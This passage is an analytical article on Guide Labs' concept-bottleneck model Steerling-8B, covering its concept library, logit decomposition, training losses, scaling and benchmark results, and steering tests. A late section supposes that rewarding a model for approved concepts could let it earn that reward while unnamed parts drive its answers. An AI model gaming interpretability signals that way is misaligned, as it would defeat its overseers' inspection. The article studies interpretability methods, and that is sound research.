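2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral-Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts.
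3. They trained a small classifier on the results and used it to label the whole corpus of about 11 billion passages.

The library has 33,732 entries, including short extra lists for things like tone. People chose the extra lists, the prompts and the cut-offs, but nobody had to label the corpus by hand.

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators, shown only the words most closely associated with each concept, found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and rated 17 per cent incoherent. In a second round, on 34 concepts, people rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 and human-written ones 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that a language model can name concepts as well as people can.

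The labels on individual passages are weaker. Mistral-Small rated the relevance of the classifier's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The true quality may be better, since people tended to give somewhat higher ratings than Mistral-Small in earlier stages of the project. Still, Steerling learned its concepts from labels that are often only loosely related to the text.

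### How the concept module splits a prediction

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64. For each position, its 32 transformer layers produce a list of 4,096 activations, h. The concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The named part, k̂, is a sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The part û is a similar sum over 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which have no names during training. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

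The output layer is linear, so the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) for a token y splits in the same way:

logit = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the weights for "won" are (1, 2), which gives a logit of 4. If the named part is (1.2, 0.3), the discovered part (0.5, 0.6) and the residual (0.3, 0.1), their contributions are 1.8, 1.7 and 0.5, which add up to 4.

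This split would be exact whatever the named part contained. If the named part were replaced with the arbitrary vector (−1, 2), the residual would become (2.5, −1.6), and the contributions would be 3, 1.7 and −0.7, which still add up to 4. Since the three parts always sum to h, the finished model gives the same output as it would if h went straight to the output layer. The exact split is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything. The residual also bypasses the concepts, as in PCBM-h, so Steerling doesn't meet the output constraint.

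### Training the module with the model

Any pressure to use the concepts has to come from training. Guide Labs adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss:

- The *concept loss* compares the named activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model calculates the chance that a concept appears at least once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − activation) over the masked tokens. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75.
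- The *reconstruction loss* trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts.
- The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts.

Training also randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10 per cent in pretraining and 30 per cent afterwards, so that the model relies on it less.

To limit leakage, the researchers replace the model's named activations with the labels during training, always at first and then half the time. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they let the rate fall to zero. The model's capability hardly changed, but a language model rated the match between the concept vectors and their names at only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept replacing half. The language-modelling loss alone thus does little to preserve the concepts' meanings, just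 as a post-hoc head can work with meaningless scores. Steerling did better, with a rating of 3.77 after a later phase of training in which the rate fell to zero.

Another test removed the residual from the smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, was about 36 per cent with the residual and 31 per cent without it. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The company therefore kept the residual.

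This result conflicts with the earlier *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). Its equations have no residual, yet it reports that models with and without the concept module performed almost equally well. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), adds that deleting the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This finding is easier to reconcile with the test on the smaller model, because Steerling had the residual for most of its training and learned to work with parts of it missing. Steerling also kept its 101,196 discovered concepts, so the finding doesn't show that the named concepts are enough.

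### Whether the cost grows with scale

Guide Labs trained four families of models: a standard kind that predicts the next token, a diffusion kind like Steerling, and a version of each with the concept module. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget allows. They then fitted a curve to those losses for each family:

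| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Estimated floor on the loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

With an exponent of −0.060, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for −0.070. The company concludes that the concept module causes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

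The offset is a change in the exponents. With a fixed penalty in loss, both versions would improve at the same rate and one would stay slightly behind. Taken literally, the table implies that concept models improve faster and will eventually overtake ordinary ones. Guide Labs doesn't believe this and thinks the fitted slopes are probably too steep. Every model has the same concept library, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters when the rest of the network has only 10 million. This makes the smallest concept models unusually inefficient, which exaggerates the improvement as models grow.

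The same distortion could hide a penalty for organising the model around named concepts, even if that penalty grows slowly with model size. The burden of the library shrinks as models get larger, and this could outweigh the growing penalty. One way to check would be to leave the smallest models out of the fit. The intervals on the floor estimates are too wide to settle the question.

The comparison also covers a limited range of compute. The budgets Guide Labs lists for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, though it describes the range as three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰. The results make a steep penalty unlikely within that tenfold range, but they are weak evidence about frontier models, which use far more compute.

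Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest compute budget in the study. The fitted curve for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was slightly optimistic but fairly good for such a large extrapolation. But the curve was fitted to smaller concept models, so it doesn't show how an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have done with the same data and compute.

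The module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters, and Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1 per cent in frontier models. That assumes the library stays the same size, but the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept adds two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million would add about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as Steerling has in total. Guide Labs could compress them, as it already does with the discovered concepts, but the small overhead depends on the kind of fixed vocabulary that the bitter lesson warns about.

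### Comparisons with other models

The company also compares Steerling with other organisations' models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute:

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
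| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11 per cent lower, close to the company's figure of roughly 10 per cent. That average combines two older models, which Steerling narrowly beats, and four newer ones, which lead it by 8 to 16 points. Steerling's advantage over LLaMA2 comes mostly from mathematics. A later phase of training with more mathematical text raised its GSM8K score from 14 to 44 per cent, so the choice of data can easily outweigh any effect of the concept module.

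The gap is larger among versions trained to follow instructions. Steerling averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26 per cent lower than the 45.4 average of the five other models. Some of that gap is surely due to differences in compute and training data. These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they can't isolate how much the module itself lowers performance.

### How much the named concepts contribute

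Guide Labs measures "concept contribution" by taking the absolute values of the three parts of a logit and dividing the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. Steerling scores 0.876, and its instruction-following version scores 0.893. In the example above, the score is (1.8 + 1.7)/4, or 0.875. With the arbitrary named part, it is (3 + 1.7)/5.4, or 0.87, so the score can be high even if the named concepts are meaningless.

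The score also combines named and discovered concepts, and the published figures don't separate them, so the named concepts' share could in principle be anything from almost nothing to 0.876. There is reason to think the discovered concepts account for much of the score. The reconstruction loss trains them to supply everything the named concepts leave out, and the named concepts are labeled by whole passages, typically of 150 tokens or more, which gives little information about the next token. In one test on the smaller model, compressing only the discovered concepts' vectors lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

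The discovered concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one after the common theme of the tokens its vector promotes most. Examples include concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken characters. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, while most concepts named before training scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Three-quarters of the concepts in this trained-in design depend on post-hoc naming, with the same risk that a name fits only part of what the vector encodes.

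Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect the named concepts better and keep them more separate from the discovered ones, and that more training data makes the concept vectors match their names better. If this holds up, it is important for the trained-in reply because the concepts would become more legible with scale. Ismail and colleagues had found, using a different measure, that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes.

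Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, about as many as the classifier gave in Guide Labs' tests, a model that assigned every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs also reports a 96.2 per cent AUC for detecting known concepts, which is much better evidence.

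The company also says that Steerling separates named from discovered concepts better than predicted. Its independence loss is 1.55, while a curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16. But the curve that treats model size and data separately, which generally fits the smaller models better, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the separation is much worse than expected. After instruction training, the loss rose to 2.86.

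### Whether the concepts only look causal

All these measurements come from Guide Labs, and two of its four main metrics are also terms in the training loss. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post named after the released model, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The post is short and reports no test.

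The objection is too strong as a claim about the last step of the computation. If a user lowers a concept's activation and holds the residual fixed, the logits change by exactly the amount the split predicts. Recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change.

There is also experimental evidence that concepts have an effect. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the activations in Steerling's later layers and asked a language model to rate the resulting text on two scales from 0 to 2:

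| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Prompt that describes the concept | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept vector, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Concept vector, after the later training phase | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the vectors brought out their concepts more strongly than a prompt did, so the concept names are unlikely to be arbitrary. However, the resulting text was worse, and steering improved partly because the later phase trained the model to respond to added vectors.

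The objection is stronger when applied to Steerling's ordinary answers. The model might output "won" because of the grammar and the preceding words, and also activate "football" because the passage is about football. The football vector may then add a little to the logit for "won" without being the main reason for it. Training a second model with the same labels shuffled between passages would help test this. If the shuffled model had the same concept contribution, that figure would not be evidence of what the concepts mean. Guide Labs has released Steerling's weights, so outsiders can at least test the finished model.

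The risk would grow if developers rewarded a model for using approved concepts, which Guide Labs suggests as a future direction. The model could then earn the reward by activating those concepts while the discovered concepts and the residual determined its answer. At present, training only rewards it for labelling text correctly, which creates much less pressure to hide anything.

### What a layer at the end can constrain

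The concept module comes after the last transformer layer, so it can't constrain the computation inside the backbone. The backbone can use any features to predict the next token, as long as the final activations also support the concept labels. Guide Labs accepts that its guarantees cover only particular questions about the output and don't make the whole model understandable.

Information also passes between positions without going through the module. When Steerling generates a new block of text, its layers read activations stored from inside the backbone for earlier blocks. A plan the model formed 50 words ago could therefore affect the next word without appearing as a named concept at the earlier position.

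Training the backbone and module together lets the concept loss change the backbone's weights, which a post-hoc layer can't do. The backbone therefore learns to represent the named concepts, perhaps in its earlier layers too. The steering experiments suggest that this influence is uneven. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts that Guide Labs tried, mostly rarer ones, never became active in the module, however strongly it added their vectors to the earlier layers. For these concepts at least, the direction that represents the concept at the output didn't work as that concept in the earlier layers.

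A real internal constraint would need a concept layer between earlier layers, with no residual and no access to unnamed activations from other positions. HellaSwag scores dropped when Guide Labs removed the residual, which suggests that this constraint would considerably reduce performance, even with thousands of discovered concepts to carry the remaining information.

### The two approaches compared

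| | Post-hoc bottleneck | Trained-in image bottleneck | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor for the label-free method | Full training, with concept labels for every image | About 161,000 processor-hours of pretraining, plus machine labelling of the corpus |
| Use on existing models | Yes, with access to activations | Only by retraining | No, the method starts from scratch |
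| Accuracy | Almost no loss to 18 points on CIFAR-100 | 2.4 points lower on birds, slightly better on knee x-rays | About 11 per cent below the average of peers with more compute; no matched model at this size |
| Output constraint | Met without a residual path | Met | Not met |
| Information constraint | Not enforced | Not enforced | Encouraged by training, not guaranteed |
| Internal constraint | None | None before the concept layer | None, though training shapes the backbone |

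Training the concepts in is probably better for a developer who is about to train a model anyway and needs the backbone to represent particular concepts well. Steerling, the version Guide Labs has scaled up, doesn't provide stronger constraints, since it fails to meet the output constraint that a simple post-hoc bottleneck meets.

Training the concepts in also makes them harder to revise, because adding an important concept that was left out may take another long and expensive training run. Guide Labs says its recipe could also apply to fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees, which might be a cheaper compromise. To fine-tune, a developer who has only a finished model would have to change its weights and check again that it had kept its other abilities.
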